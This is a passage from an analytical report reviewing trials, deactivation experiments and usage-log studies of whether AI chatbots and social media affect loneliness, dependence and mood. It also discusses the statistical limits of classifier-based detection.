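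Guingrich and Graziano also asked people how much their daily task had helped or harmed their social life and their relationships with family and friends. Those who saw Replika as more human, for example by attributing consciousness to it, reported more benefit. By the last day, the correlation was 0.71, which is very strong for survey answers. But seeing Replika as human was not significantly related to scores for social health.

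These users may have been wrong about the benefit. Someone who feels warmly towards Replika may assume that it has been good for him, in which case both answers come from the same enthusiasm. But the social health scale covers broad features of a person's life and could easily miss a small improvement, such as one better conversation with a sister. Either way, if researchers had surveyed Replika users about whether the app had helped them, the most favorable answers would have come from people whose social health was, as far as the researchers could tell, no better than anyone else's.

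With 78 people in one group and 77 in the other, a simple comparison would reliably detect only effects of about 0.45 SD or larger. The trial is evidence against a large change in three weeks, for better or worse. It doesn't conflict with the French result, because it would probably have missed an effect several times larger than the smallest one Fréget and colleagues could detect.

### Minutes that people chose for themselves

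Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and OpenAI ran the best-known trial of emotional dependence, and also analysed usage logs as part of the same project. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to type, talk to a neutral voice or talk to a more expressive one. They also randomly assigned people to discuss personal topics (such as what they were most grateful for), impersonal topics or anything they liked.

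The paper's first version reported several differences between these conditions. For instance, people who used voice were slightly less lonely and less emotionally dependent than those who typed, and people who discussed personal topics were slightly lonelier than those who chose their own topics. The estimated differences in loneliness were only about 0.03 or 0.04 on a scale from 1 to 4. In the abstract of a revised version, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), the researchers say they detected no significant effects of the conditions. The claim that voice protects people from loneliness should therefore no longer be cited as a finding of this trial.

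Both versions report that people who used ChatGPT more were lonelier at the end, spent less time with other people, and showed more emotional dependence and compulsive use. This is the trial's most quoted result, but the amount of use was not randomly assigned. Everyone had the same five-minute minimum and chose how much longer to continue. Daily averages ranged from one minute to almost 28.

The researchers adjusted for how lonely people were at the start, which accounts for the possibility that lonely people might talk to ChatGPT for longer, but not for changes during the month. If a man's girlfriend leaves him in the second week, he may become lonelier and also spend more evenings talking to ChatGPT, even if the chatbot has no effect on him or makes the month a little easier.

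After the four weeks, participants were on average less lonely than before and spent less time with other people. Fang and colleagues warn against attributing either change to ChatGPT, because every group used it. Holidays or the time of year could explain both. The French trial avoids this problem because its control group went through the same winter.

Participants may have had little chance to become dependent. They averaged 5.3 minutes a day, barely more than the minimum, and 71.5% had never used a companion chatbot. After the first week, their emotional dependence averaged 1.45 on a scale from 1 to 5. Fang and colleagues cite an estimate that people spend about four times as long with companion chatbots as with assistants such as ChatGPT. The trial is a good test of whether a few minutes with one version of ChatGPT do more harm than a few minutes with another, but it is much less informative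 about people who talk to a companion for hours late at night.

### Trials in which chatbots helped

Other experiments found that chatbots reduce loneliness. The most influential are in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues, 2024), later published in the *Journal of Consumer Research*. De Freitas told the Stanford Social Innovation Review that he had built a friendly, caring chatbot on GPT-3 and noticed that 15 minutes with it made him feel better.

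Knowledge at Wharton describes experiments in which people talked to different versions of a chatbot. A deliberately useless version had no effect on loneliness, a helpful but unemotional one reduced it slightly, and a warm one reduced it about as much as talking to another person did. Since the useless version had no effect, people probably didn't feel better merely because they had spent 15 minutes doing something. In another study, people talked to the warm chatbot for 15 minutes a day for a week and again reported feeling less lonely.

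This relief is probably real. Ruo-Ning Li's students also felt better after talking to Sam. But someone can feel better after each conversation and still be lonelier over the month, as an example with invented numbers shows.

Suppose a woman's loneliness is 50 out of 100 when she first opens a chatbot app, and each evening's conversation lowers it by 7 points. Because she sees her friends slightly less than before, her level at the start of each conversation also rises by 0.1 points a day. After 28 days, she opens the app at 52.8 and closes it at 45.8. A researcher who asked her before and after every conversation would correctly record a 7-point drop each time, while one who asked her only at the start and end of the four weeks would correctly record a 2.8-point rise.

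She can feel the 7-point drop and knows what caused it, but she can't feel a rise of 0.1 points a day, so she is likely to recommend the app to her friends.

The French trial measured loneliness only at the start and the end, so we don't know whether this pattern occurred there, but the three-week results of Ibrahim and colleagues, described earlier, fit it.

PsyPost reports that using Replika eased loneliness in a randomised trial of 120 students who were already severely lonely. This result is harder to dismiss as momentary relief. However, the students followed a detailed plan that included sharing their feelings regularly, completing psychological assessments and getting help with their studies. This was closer to guided self-help than to chatting about one's day, and the plan may account for much of the improvement. Severely lonely people also have more room to improve, and perhaps fewer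 friends for a chatbot to displace.

Older people who live alone may be in a similar position. Nearly 1,000 older adults in New York used a chatbot in a pilot programme that reported a fall in loneliness, according to Osmonbekov. Elizabeth Dunn, the senior researcher on the Canadian trial, thinks companions could be more valuable to isolated elderly people than to students, who have plenty of chances to meet others. But crediting the New York chatbot with the fall would require knowing how loneliness changed among similar people who did not have the chatbot. Participants in the MIT trial also became less lonely, and its researchers could not say why.

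### Why the results differ

The last column of the table, calculated with the formula above, shows the smallest effect that a simple comparison of two groups would reliably detect. Adjusting for people's starting scores makes a trial more sensitive, so these figures are only for comparing the trials with each other.

| Trial | Length | Chatbot group compared with | Loneliness | Detectable effect |
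|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fréget and colleagues | 28 days | People carrying on as usual | Higher | 0.06 SD (as planned) |
| Ruo-Ning Li and colleagues | 14 days | A one-sentence journal | No clear difference | about 0.4 SD |
| Guingrich and Graziano | 21 days | Word games | No clear difference | about 0.45 SD |
| Fang and colleagues | 28 days | Other versions of ChatGPT | No clear difference | about 0.2 SD (text or voice) |
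| Severely lonely students with Replika | – | A control group | Lower | about 0.5 SD (if groups were equal) |

Much of the apparent disagreement is due to sample size. Three trials found no clear effect on loneliness, but all were too small to reliably detect a slight one. They could have missed a slight harm or a slight benefit, so they are not good evidence that chatbots are harmless or that they are harmful.

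The trials also measure different things because their comparison groups differ. The same chatbot could be worse for people than spending the evening as usual, about as good as keeping a diary, and clearly worse than talking to a new acquaintance. If thinking about themselves every day made the French participants lonelier, the journal group in the Canadian trial could have become lonelier for the same reason, which would have hidden the chatbot's effect. But writing a single sentence a day leaves little room for brooding, so this explanation is only a guess.

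The French trial deserves the most weight for ordinary adults who talk to general-purpose chatbots about their lives. It was by far the largest, it compared the chatbot with what people would otherwise have done, and it measured loneliness well after most of the conversations had ended. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026), which tested stopping AI use instead, supports the French result. The French result should not be applied to severely lonely people in a structured programme, for whom the evidence is more hopeful but much more limited.

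The first four trials in the table lasted at most four weeks, and their volunteers were often people who would not have sought out a chatbot for company. Daily conversations they didn't ask for may irritate such people or make them think about how lonely they are. People who choose a companion app might get more from it or be more easily drawn in.

Researchers can test this by recruiting people who already use chatbots heavily and paying some of them to stop, since they can't reasonably make volunteers talk to a companion chatbot for three hours a night.

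## Experiments that remove social media or chatbots from people's lives

In a deactivation experiment, researchers pay randomly chosen people to stop using a product. This can reveal effects that users have never noticed, since they may no longer remember what their evenings were like without the product. Economists have mostly run these experiments on Facebook and Instagram, but in 2026 researchers completed one on chatbots.

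### How the experiment works

Researchers first ask people how much money they would need to give up the product for a few weeks. People might exaggerate if they thought they were haggling. *Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to prevent this, in which each participant names a price before the researchers draw an offer at random. Only people whose price is no higher than the offer can take it.

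A student who would need $50 to quit Instagram for four weeks does best by saying $50. If she says $80 and the randomly drawn offer is $60, she misses a deal she would have liked. If she says $30 and the offer is $40, she gets less than she needs to make quitting worthwhile.

The researchers then randomly divide the people who would quit for an affordable sum into two groups. They pay one group to stay away for the whole period. The control group often quits too, but only for a day or a week, so that everyone feels part of a study about quitting and fewer of the controls drop out.

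Next, the researchers check who really stayed away, using the platform's records or software that blocks the product. Some people always cheat, so the researchers may scale up the result:

effect of quitting = difference in outcome between the groups ÷ difference in use between the groups

Researchers survey both groups at the end of the experiment, and often check weeks later whether people have gone back to the product. If the group assigned to quit reduced its use by only 87% relative to the control group, a difference in mood of 0.052 standard deviations (SD) between the groups would imply an effect of 0.060 SD for someone who quit completely.

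### Weeks without Facebook or Instagram

In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues paid Americans to deactivate Facebook for four weeks. Their overall well-being index improved by 0.09 standard deviations, and they used Facebook less after the payments ended. The improvement was larger among people who felt worse at the start.

Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues later ran a much larger study, *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (2025). They recruited 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users before the 2020 American election. They offered 27% of them $150 to stay off the platform for six weeks and the rest $25 to stay off for the first week. Afterwards, participants reported how often in the past four weeks they had felt happy, depressed or anxious.

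Quitting Facebook improved an index of the three answers by 0.060 standard deviations, and quitting Instagram improved it by 0.041. Averaged over both platforms and all three feelings, the improvement was about the same size as four people in a hundred saying they felt happy "often" instead of "sometimes".

The Instagram result is weaker. The researchers had planned to examine 61 outcomes, most of them political. With the usual 5% threshold, about three of the 61 would look significant by chance even if quitting did nothing. After a correction for this, the Facebook result remained significant, but the Instagram result did not. Women aged 18 to 24 gained most from quitting Instagram (0.111 SD), while people over 35 gained most from quitting Facebook. The researchers had not planned these comparisons, so another experiment should test them before anyone relies on them.

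Participants therefore demanded money to give up something whose absence slightly improved their mood. This may be rational, since people also use Facebook to hear about a cousin's wedding or sell a sofa, and they may care more about those things than about a small improvement in mood. But they could hardly have taken an improvement of 0.06 SD into account, because it is too small for anyone to notice. A company that took users' reluctance to leave as evidence of their well-being would make the same mistake as one that relied on thumbs ratings.

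### Habit and other people's accounts

Habit is one reason people might demand payment to give up something that does little for their mood. *Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026) summarises a 2020 experiment in which about 2,000 American adults installed an app that recorded their screen time. For three weeks, some of them earned $2.50 for every hour they cut from their social media use. This group cut its use by 56 minutes a day, or 39%. Six weeks after the payments ended, they were still using social media 12 minutes a day less than the control group, so using it less had become a habit.

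Other participants received a tool for setting daily limits on their own apps. They had no financial reason to use it, but 89% did, and their social media use fell by 16%. On average, they were willing to pay $4.20 to keep the tool for another three weeks, which suggests that they had trouble limiting their use without it.

From these results, the economists estimate that participants would have used social media 31% less, or 48 minutes less a day, without self-control problems. This does not mean social media left them worse off overall, since people can use something more than they would like and still value it highly. *Digital Addiction* (2022), the original paper, also reports that people seemed only partly aware of their self-control problems. A survey asking whether they used their phones too much would therefore miss some of the problem.

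People may also stay on social media because everyone else does. Bursztyn and colleagues asked more than 1,000 American college students to put a price on four weeks without TikTok or Instagram under different conditions.

| Average answer | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Payment users would need to quit alone | $55 | $47 |
| Payment they would need if the other participants at their university were also asked to quit | $39 | $37 |
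| Amount users would pay for all participants there to quit, themselves included | $24 | $6 |
| The same, with non-users' answers included | $43 | $9 |

The average user would demand $55 to leave TikTok on their own but would pay $24 to have everyone leave, themselves included. Bursztyn and colleagues call this a product market trap, in which people feel they have to use a product they wish did not exist. When they asked users who wanted a platform gone why they stayed, the most common answer was fear of missing out. By contrast, only 5% of the students wanted to live without a maps app.

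The evidence is stronger for TikTok than for Instagram. Only 46% of Instagram users would have paid to be rid of it. The participants were also students, who may depend more than older people on what their friends are doing online.

A student in this trap has little to complain to TikTok about, because her account works well. She could delete it, but she would be worse off as long as her friends kept theirs.

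### Expectations, small effects and substitutes

Experiments on quitting Facebook cannot use a placebo, because participants know whether they have quit. Many have also read that social media is bad for them. Some may report feeling better because they expect to, or because they want their six weeks of effort to have been worthwhile. The control group's week without Facebook reduces this problem, since both groups know they are in the same kind of study, but Allcott and colleagues acknowledge that it cannot remove it. The whole effect is only 0.06 standard deviations, so even a small bias in what participants report could produce it.

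*No, That Viral Study Doesn't Show You Can Improve Your Mental Health* (Nicastro, 2025) quotes the psychologist Christopher Ferguson, who has a different objection. He argues that psychologists should not trust effects smaller than about 0.21 SD, because large samples make many meaningless differences statistically significant, and that people begin to notice an effect only at about 0.41 SD. He also points out that the three mood questions are not clinically validated measures of depression or anxiety.

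Ferguson is right that small effects need more care, since a slight flaw in a study can create one. But a fixed threshold of 0.21 SD would rule out any smaller effect, however well researchers had measured it. If his figure for what people notice is right, a product could also make all its users worse off by 0.3 SD without any of them noticing, which is a good reason not to wait for complaints.

People in the experiments also moved most or all of the time they had spent on Facebook or Instagram to other apps. Those who quit Facebook used it 37 minutes a day less, but their total time on phone apps fell by only 9 minutes. Those who quit Instagram did not cut their total time at all. The results therefore mostly compare these platforms with the apps people used instead, such as YouTube, TikTok or a web browser. If those apps affect mood in a similar way, the experiments understate the effect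 of social media as a whole, which is the pre-emption problem described earlier.

The results apply only to a small and unusual group. Meta, which owns both platforms, invited people to the study, and fewer than 1% of them completed it. The study also excluded everyone who wanted more than $25 a week to quit. Those people may get the most out of Facebook or find it hardest to stop, so their absence could bias the results in either direction.

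Smaller experiments have had conflicting results. In Wadsley and Ihssen (2023), *Restricting social networking site use for one week produces varied effects*, 51 young adults greatly reduced their use for a week and reported weaker negative feelings but also weaker positive ones. Some of the other studies reviewed in that paper found that people became lonelier or less satisfied with life without social media, while others found no change. Most of these experiments were far too small to detect an effect of 0.06 SD.

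Even so, deactivation experiments are better evidence than surveys that compare heavy and light users. When Allcott and colleagues tried such comparisons on their own data, the estimates were biased in unpredictable directions, and some had the wrong sign.

### Facebook's arrival at American colleges

Paying one person to quit cannot show what would happen if nobody around her used the product. *Social Media and Mental Health* (Braghieri, Levy and Makarin, 2022) came closer by studying Facebook's staged rollout to American colleges in 2004 and 2005. When Facebook opened to a college, many students there gained access at once, while students at colleges it had not yet reached had none.

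The researchers compared how students' mental health changed at colleges that had Facebook and at colleges that did not have it yet. Suppose that the share of students reporting depression rose from 20% to 24% at a college that got Facebook, and from 21% to 22% at one that was still waiting. The estimated effect is then

(24 − 20) − (22 − 21) = 3 percentage points

Subtracting the change at the waiting college removes the effect of anything that happened at both colleges, such as a recession or a hard winter. With the real data, Braghieri and colleagues estimated that Facebook worsened an index of mental health by 0.085 SD, an effect about 40% larger than the improvement from quitting Facebook in 2020.

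Comparing colleges that got Facebook earlier with those that got it later avoids several of the objections. Students did not volunteer to quit anything, so they had no effort to justify, and the estimate includes effects on students whose friends had joined. The method can also detect harm that students did not attribute to Facebook. But it fails if something else changed at the same time at the colleges that got Facebook first. Facebook was also a different product then, with no news feed and less than a hundredth of the users it had in 2020.

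The two methods support each other because they have different weaknesses: wishful thinking about quitting could bias the randomised experiment, and differences between colleges could bias the college study. Facebook probably made people's mood slightly worse on average, though neither method shows how large the effect is today.

### Project Mercury

Meta ran its own deactivation study, Project Mercury, with the survey firm Nielsen in 2020. The study became public through court filings by American school districts suing Meta and other companies. Horwitz (2025), *Meta buried 'causal' evidence of social media harm, US court filings allege*, describes these filings. According to an internal document quoted there, people who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison.

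The school districts allege that Meta then cancelled further work and did not publish the result. They say Meta internally dismissed the findings as tainted by the "existing media narrative" about the company, although its staff assured Nick Clegg, then head of global public policy, that the conclusions were valid. One employee allegedly worried that staying silent would resemble the tobacco industry's behaviour. The districts also allege that Meta told Congress it could not quantify whether its products harmed teenage girls.

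Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, replied that the company had stopped the study because its method was flawed, and said the lawsuit relied on "cherrypicked quotes". The internal documents were still sealed when Horwitz reported the dispute in November 2025, so outsiders could not check the method. In March 2026, a court in another case, K.G.M. v. Meta, found Meta and Google liable for deliberately designing addictive platforms, but that does not settle whether the Nielsen study was sound.

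Meta's objection could be right, since participants who had read for years that Facebook was bad for them might well have reported feeling better without it. But a company with this doubt can run a better study, and Meta helped carry one out that same year. This was the six-week experiment described above, in which even the control group deactivated for a week. The academics had the final say over the analysis and the text, and Meta could not block publication. That study also found an improvement, but it measured the effect of five additional weeks of deactivation, so it did not repeat Mercury's test.

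If the allegation is true, measuring outcomes is not enough to make public a harm that users never reported, because a company can find the harm and not disclose it.

### What people say a month without AI is worth

Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026), in *What is Generative AI Worth?*, asked American users of AI chatbots whether they would give up all such tools for a month for money. Each person saw one randomly chosen amount between $1 and $500 and answered yes or no. The researchers used the share who refused each amount to estimate how much money users would demand.

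| | July 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Users surveyed | 1,491 | 1,908 |
| Average payment demanded | $98 | $124.50 |
| Median payment demanded | $3.40 | $11.40 |

The paper also gives the 2025 median as $2.27 in places, but the median rose sharply whichever figure is used. The average is much higher than the median because a minority of users value AI very highly. Half would give it up for about $11, while 12% refused even $500. The researchers multiplied the average by the number of American users to estimate that generative AI was worth $172 billion a year to those users, up from $116 billion.

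These figures measure how much people want to keep AI, not how it affects their well-being. The question was hypothetical, so nobody had to go without AI for a month and find out how their lives would change. People can estimate how many hours of work ChatGPT saves them, but their answers can't account for effects they don't know about. The woman in the previous section's example would probably have demanded a lot of money to give up her evening conversations, which relieved her loneliness while her underlying loneliness slowly grew.

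An addictive product would score especially high on this measure, because the harder a product is to give up, the more money people demand to do so. Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge that they have not accounted for "digital addiction" or the loss of expertise.

Part of the price may also reflect other people's use, as with TikTok. In *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!*, a South Korean study by Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026), one student used to think using AI was cheating but had come to believe "you're the only one losing out if you don't" use it. Nobody seems to have asked chatbot users what they would pay for everyone in their class or office to stop together.

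### Two weeks without AI assistants

*AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* reports an experiment from the early summer of 2026 with 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day. The researchers randomly assigned 306 of them to give up AI assistants for two weeks and 319 to do so for one day. A browser extension blocked 36 AI services and checked participants' ChatGPT accounts for messages sent from other devices.

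Loneliness fell by 0.10 SD more in the two-week group than in the control group. People who went without AI also interacted with more people in person and felt they had more social support. They did not spend significantly more or less time working. Neither their mood nor their broader psychological well-being improved significantly.

The result is surprising because most participants were not using ChatGPT for company. 84% used it most often for productivity, and a fifth had never used AI for social purposes. Some said they turned to other people for help they would normally have got from AI, such as asking relatives for recipes or brainstorming with colleagues. If each question to ChatGPT replaces a short conversation with another person, a user could become lonelier without ever discussing her feelings with it, and she would have no reason to blame ChatGPT.

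Of the participants who went without AI for two weeks, 42% said their social lives had improved, and another 42% reported little or no change.

A study by Oh and colleagues shows how such conversations disappear. Ten workers and students gave up AI for four working days and kept a diary. Several had come to see asking someone for help as a burden on that person, and one feared being called a "finger princess", Korean slang for someone who asks others what she could easily look up. When they had to ask people anyway, some got better help than AI usually gave them. Tasks also took longer than participants expected, and some put work off until they could use AI again. With ten participants and no control group, the study cannot show how common any of this is, but it suggests that people may not notice how much they rely on AI until they lose it.

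In the American trial, the statistical evidence for an effect on loneliness was only moderate (p = 0.03), and the researchers had chosen a sample size meant to detect effects three times as large. When a study this size finds a small effect, its estimate is often too high.

More people also dropped out of the control group. Only 74% of them completed the final survey, compared with 86% of the two-week group, perhaps because the two-week group stood to earn $80 for quitting, while the control group stood to earn less than $6. If the additional people who stayed in the two-week group were all among the least lonely, that alone could make the group look about 0.25 standard deviations less lonely in a simple comparison of final answers. Such an extreme pattern is unlikely, and the result changed little when the researchers reweighted the data to correct for the dropouts.

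Participants' expectations could have affected these results too, although people who just wanted to please the researchers would probably have reported a better mood as well. A follow-up two weeks later is harder to interpret. The difference in loneliness had grown to 0.16 SD, and people who had given up AI said they were using it less than the control group was. But the ChatGPT records that some participants shared showed no clear difference in use. Renewed friendships may have continued after the experiment, or some people may have reported the habits they hoped to have.

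The American trial's result is consistent with that of the French trial, in which people who had daily personal conversations with AI became lonelier. The French trial added AI and the American one removed it, so they are unlikely to share all the same flaws. Together they make it fairly plausible that AI has a small effect on loneliness. They provide weaker evidence about people who depend on a companion app, because the American researchers accepted only people willing to give up AI for $40 a week.

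A smaller University of Calgary study, *How AI Chatbots Affect Cognition, Behavior, and Physiology across Access/Abstinence Phases*, could help explain how people react to losing AI. Participants first use AI as usual, then have a block they can bypass, then one they cannot, and finally return to normal use. They answer questions three times a day and visit a laboratory five times for thinking tasks while sensors record their brain activity, heart activity, breathing and pupil size. The first block is a good test of self-control because it shows who gives in. The study has stopped recruiting but does not seem to have published results. If everyone goes through the phases in the same order, the researchers will have trouble separating the effect of losing AI from that of practising the tasks.

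### When companies take a chatbot away

Companies sometimes remove a chatbot that people are attached to, without running an experiment. In February 2023, Replika's maker removed erotic role-play from the app. Users wrote that their companions had turned cold, and some described feeling grief. The company restored the feature the following month for people who had joined before the change. In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in ChatGPT, and so many users objected that it brought GPT-4o back for paying subscribers within days. It permanently withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026.

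Emotional dependence includes distress when a chatbot is unavailable, so removing the chatbot can expose dependence that nobody had reported. Some users may badly miss a companion that had been making them lonelier, while others may have been harmed only by its removal. An analyst who counted only complaints would conclude that the companion had been harmless for everyone and that the removal had caused all the harm.

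Researchers cannot tell from the protests which of these cases applies. To use a removal as a natural experiment, they would need to know how users were doing before it and for months afterwards, and compare them with similar people who kept their chatbot. If GPT-4o had been making its most attached users lonelier, they might feel even lonelier in the first weeks without it, then less lonely than before it was removed. In a two-week trial, researchers could mistake the early distress for the whole effect.

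Neither removal was complete. Replika's users still had a companion, and GPT-4o's users had GPT-5 and many rival chatbots. A wider outage removes more of the alternatives but is usually too short to affect friendships. The people who posted about losing Replika or GPT-4o were also mostly those who missed it, since anyone who got back in touch with friends instead had little reason to write about it.

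## Usage patterns as signs of unreported harm

A company can look for signs of dependence without cutting off anyone's access to its chatbot, because its servers record when people open the app, how long they stay and usually what they write. Someone who talks to a chatbot until three every morning may never complain, but the company has the time of every message. Such a pattern can serve as a proxy signal, a measurable sign of a harm the company does not observe directly. Proxy signals are cheap to collect and cover people who would never answer a survey, but harmless use often produces the same patterns.

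### What a provider can see

| Pattern | Harm it might indicate | Harmless use that looks the same |
|---|---|---|
| Many hours a week | Emotional dependence, less time with other people | A programmer who works with the chatbot all day |
| Use at night | Lost sleep | Shift work or a new baby |
| Very long sessions | Compulsive use, or a delusion that grows during the conversation | Writing a novel |
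| Escalation (steadily rising use) | Growing dependence | Discovering that the chatbot can also do tax forms |
| Repeated requests for reassurance | Anxiety that the answers relieve only briefly | An unclear first answer, or a new symptom |
| Distress at a usage limit or an outage | Emotional dependence | An essay due that evening |
| Quitting and coming back | Failed attempts to stop | Cancelling a subscription over the summer to save money |
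| Mentions of cancelled plans or lost friends | Withdrawal from other people | Moving to a new city, or leaving a violent partner |

A company can calculate time spent, night use, session length and increases in use from timestamps alone. Detecting the other patterns usually requires software that classifies what people write.

Time spent is the easiest pattern to measure but a poor guide to dependence. In *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026), young adults' accounts of their own dependence did not fit definitions based on time. Sharma and colleagues likewise told their grading model not to confuse extensive use with dependence. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), a study of teenagers and companion chatbots, defines dependence by what chatbot use displaces. One user described daily use while "giving up sleep, schoolwork, and contact with people". Another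 had a panic attack after waking to find the site unavailable. The company could see the daily use and perhaps repeated attempts to log in, but it could not see that a user had given up schoolwork.

Night use and escalating use are too common to be strong signs of harm by themselves. Contemporary Pediatrics (2026) reports a study of children and teenagers in which 12.5% used generative AI at night, so flagging any night use would flag one in eight of them. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) says that people generally use ChatGPT more often, and for more kinds of task, the longer they have had it. A company could compare each person's current use with their past use, which would avoid flagging a nurse who has always worked nights. To detect unusual escalation, it would also need to compare them with people who joined at the same time.

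Attempts to stop using a chatbot are hard to interpret from usage logs. Some of the people quoted in *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse* gave up AI after deciding that it was bad for their mental health. Their accounts would become inactive in the company's logs, but so would the account of someone who had switched to a rival app and was using it even more.

### OpenAI's study of heavy voice users

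*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed study of such patterns. It was OpenAI's part of the project that also included the four-week trial with MIT. The researchers focused on Advanced Voice Mode, ChatGPT's spoken conversation feature, because they expected speech to encourage emotional use.

The researchers built 25 automatic classifiers, each of which uses a language model to answer a question about a conversation. Five broad classifiers check the whole conversation for signs of loneliness, vulnerability, problematic use, low self-esteem or dependence. If one detects such a sign, narrower classifiers check for details, such as whether the user expresses affection or ChatGPT uses a pet name like "sweetie". The software returned only the classifications, so nobody at OpenAI read the conversations.

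The team made about 36 million classifications of just over 3 million conversations. OpenAI's summary of the project, *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), reports nearly 40 million interactions, a figure that seems to refer to the classifications.

Users joined the heavy group once they ranked among the top 1,000 senders of voice messages on any one day. The researchers tracked them for the rest of the roughly three-month study and compared them with randomly chosen voice users. The heavy users triggered every classifier more often, and some classifiers more than twice as often.

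Even within this group, emotional use was concentrated in a minority of users. Among about 6,000 heavy users who mostly spoke English, the majority triggered most classifiers in fewer than 1% of their conversations, if at all. Only the top tenth triggered the classifiers regularly, and a few people did so in more than half of their conversations.

This concentration makes harm easy to miss in an average. Suppose that 10,000 of a million users become noticeably lonelier, by 1 SD, and nobody else changes. Average loneliness rises by 0.01 SD, far below the 0.06 SD that the French trial could reliably detect.

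Phang and colleagues also received 4,076 replies to a short survey, 1,743 of them from heavy users. Heavy users answered similarly to the other respondents. They were slightly more likely to consider ChatGPT a friend, but only a minority of either group did. The survey appeared as a pop-up on the website, but Advanced Voice Mode was at first available only on mobile devices, so many of the people of most interest may never have seen the survey.

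The researchers could match survey answers to classified conversations for only about 400 people. Those who called ChatGPT a friend triggered the broad classifiers more often, and more of their conversations contained affection or requests for support. This suggests that the classifiers detect something real. But a woman who tells ChatGPT that she loves it will probably also tick "friend" in a survey, and neither shows whether she is lonelier or sleeping worse than she would be without it.

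The researchers took heavy users with at least 14 days of use and, for each person, fitted a line to the daily share of conversations that triggered a classifier. Most lines were flat or falling, but a small group of users had rising ones. Some of the decline may be a return to normal, because people entered the study on an unusually busy day. The researchers also could not tell whether ChatGPT had caused the increases, because the logs did not record other possible causes, such as the loss of a job or a parent.

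### Estimates of users in crisis

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* estimated in October 2025 what share of users show signs of three serious problems in a given week. The table converts these shares into numbers of people, based on the 800 million weekly users reported in ABC7 News' *Over 1 million people talk to ChatGPT about suicide weekly*.

| Signs in conversations | Share of weekly users | Approximate number |
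|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

Some people appear in more than one row, so adding the numbers would count them more than once. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), published in February, still used the October figure for emotional attachment. OpenAI does not seem to have released newer estimates for any of the three.

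These figures show how much distress reaches the company without a complaint. By comparison, the FTC received 93 complaints about ChatGPT in a year. The figures are based on signs in text, not diagnoses, and do not show that ChatGPT made anybody ill. Many of the people planning suicide would presumably have been planning it without ChatGPT.

A weekly share also doesn't show how many people are affected over a year. If the same people were emotionally attached every week, the yearly total would be 0.15% of users. If they were different people each week, it would be 52 × 0.15%, or 7.8%. The remedies would differ too, because a few people with a lasting problem need different help from many people who each have one bad week.

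OpenAI estimated that an update to its model had reduced undesirable replies in these areas by 65% to 80%. The standard was somewhat loose, since OpenAI's clinicians agreed on whether a reply was desirable only 71% to 77% of the time. More importantly, the estimate covers only ChatGPT's replies, and OpenAI did not report whether users were any better a month later.

### Emotional conversations with Claude

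Anthropic's *How people use Claude for support, advice, and companionship* (2025) began with about 4.5 million conversations from adults using Claude's free and Pro plans. Software removed writing tasks, such as stories, and kept conversations in which people sought advice, counselling, company or roleplay for emotional or psychological reasons. These made up 2.9% of the total, and companionship and roleplay together made up less than 0.5%.

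The percentage depends heavily on the definition of emotional use. University of Michigan's *People are asking AI models for life advice* describes another Anthropic analysis, in which about 6% of a million conversations sought personal advice. The 6% includes questions such as whether to take a job offer, so it does not show that emotional use has doubled.

Both figures are also shares of conversations, not of people. A man who returns to the same conversation with Claude every evening for a month counts once, while a programmer who opens 40 new chats that month counts 40 times. Companionship could therefore take up a larger share of the time people spend chatting than of their conversations.

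Anthropic also compared the first three messages people wrote in a conversation with the last three, and found that the tone usually became slightly more positive. This may be because people describe a problem at the start and discuss it more neutrally later. Even people who do feel better after a conversation can grow lonelier over time, like the hypothetical woman who chatted every evening. Anthropic calls the absence of clear downward spirals reassuring, but acknowledges that it did not follow individual users over time and had not studied emotional dependence.

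The study is a reason not to treat long conversations as a sign of harm. Conversations with 50 or more user messages included people working through trauma and conflicts at work, but also people debating philosophy and collaborating on creative projects.

### Most flagged users are false alarms

Serious problems are rare, so even an accurate classifier mostly flags people who do not have them. Suppose a company has a million users, of whom 1,500 (0.15%) are emotionally dependent, and its classifier flags 80% of the dependent users (its sensitivity) and correctly leaves 99% of the others alone (its specificity). It would flag 1,200 dependent users and 9,985 others.

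| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dependent | 1,200 | 300 | 1,500 |
| Not dependent | 9,985 | 988,515 | 998,500 |
| Total | 11,185 | 988,815 | 1,000,000 |

share of flagged users who are dependent = 1,200 / 11,185 ≈ 11%

Catching every dependent user would raise the share of flagged users who are actually dependent to only 13%, because nearly all the errors are false alarms from the much larger group who are not dependent. Raising specificity, the proportion of non-dependent users correctly left unflagged, to 99.9% would instead bring that share to 55%.

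The same errors affect estimates of how common a problem is. The test flags 1.12% of users, more than seven times the true share. An analyst who knows the error rates can correct for this:

estimated share = (share flagged − false alarm rate) ÷ (sensitivity − false alarm rate)

If the analyst uses the correct false alarm rate of 1%, the estimate is 0.15%. If the analyst assumes 1.1% instead, the estimate falls to 0.02%, so an error of a tenth of a percentage point hides most of the problem. OpenAI warns that small differences in measurement can greatly change its estimates, but its announcement gives no error rates for its detection system, so outsiders cannot tell how far to trust the 0.15% figure.

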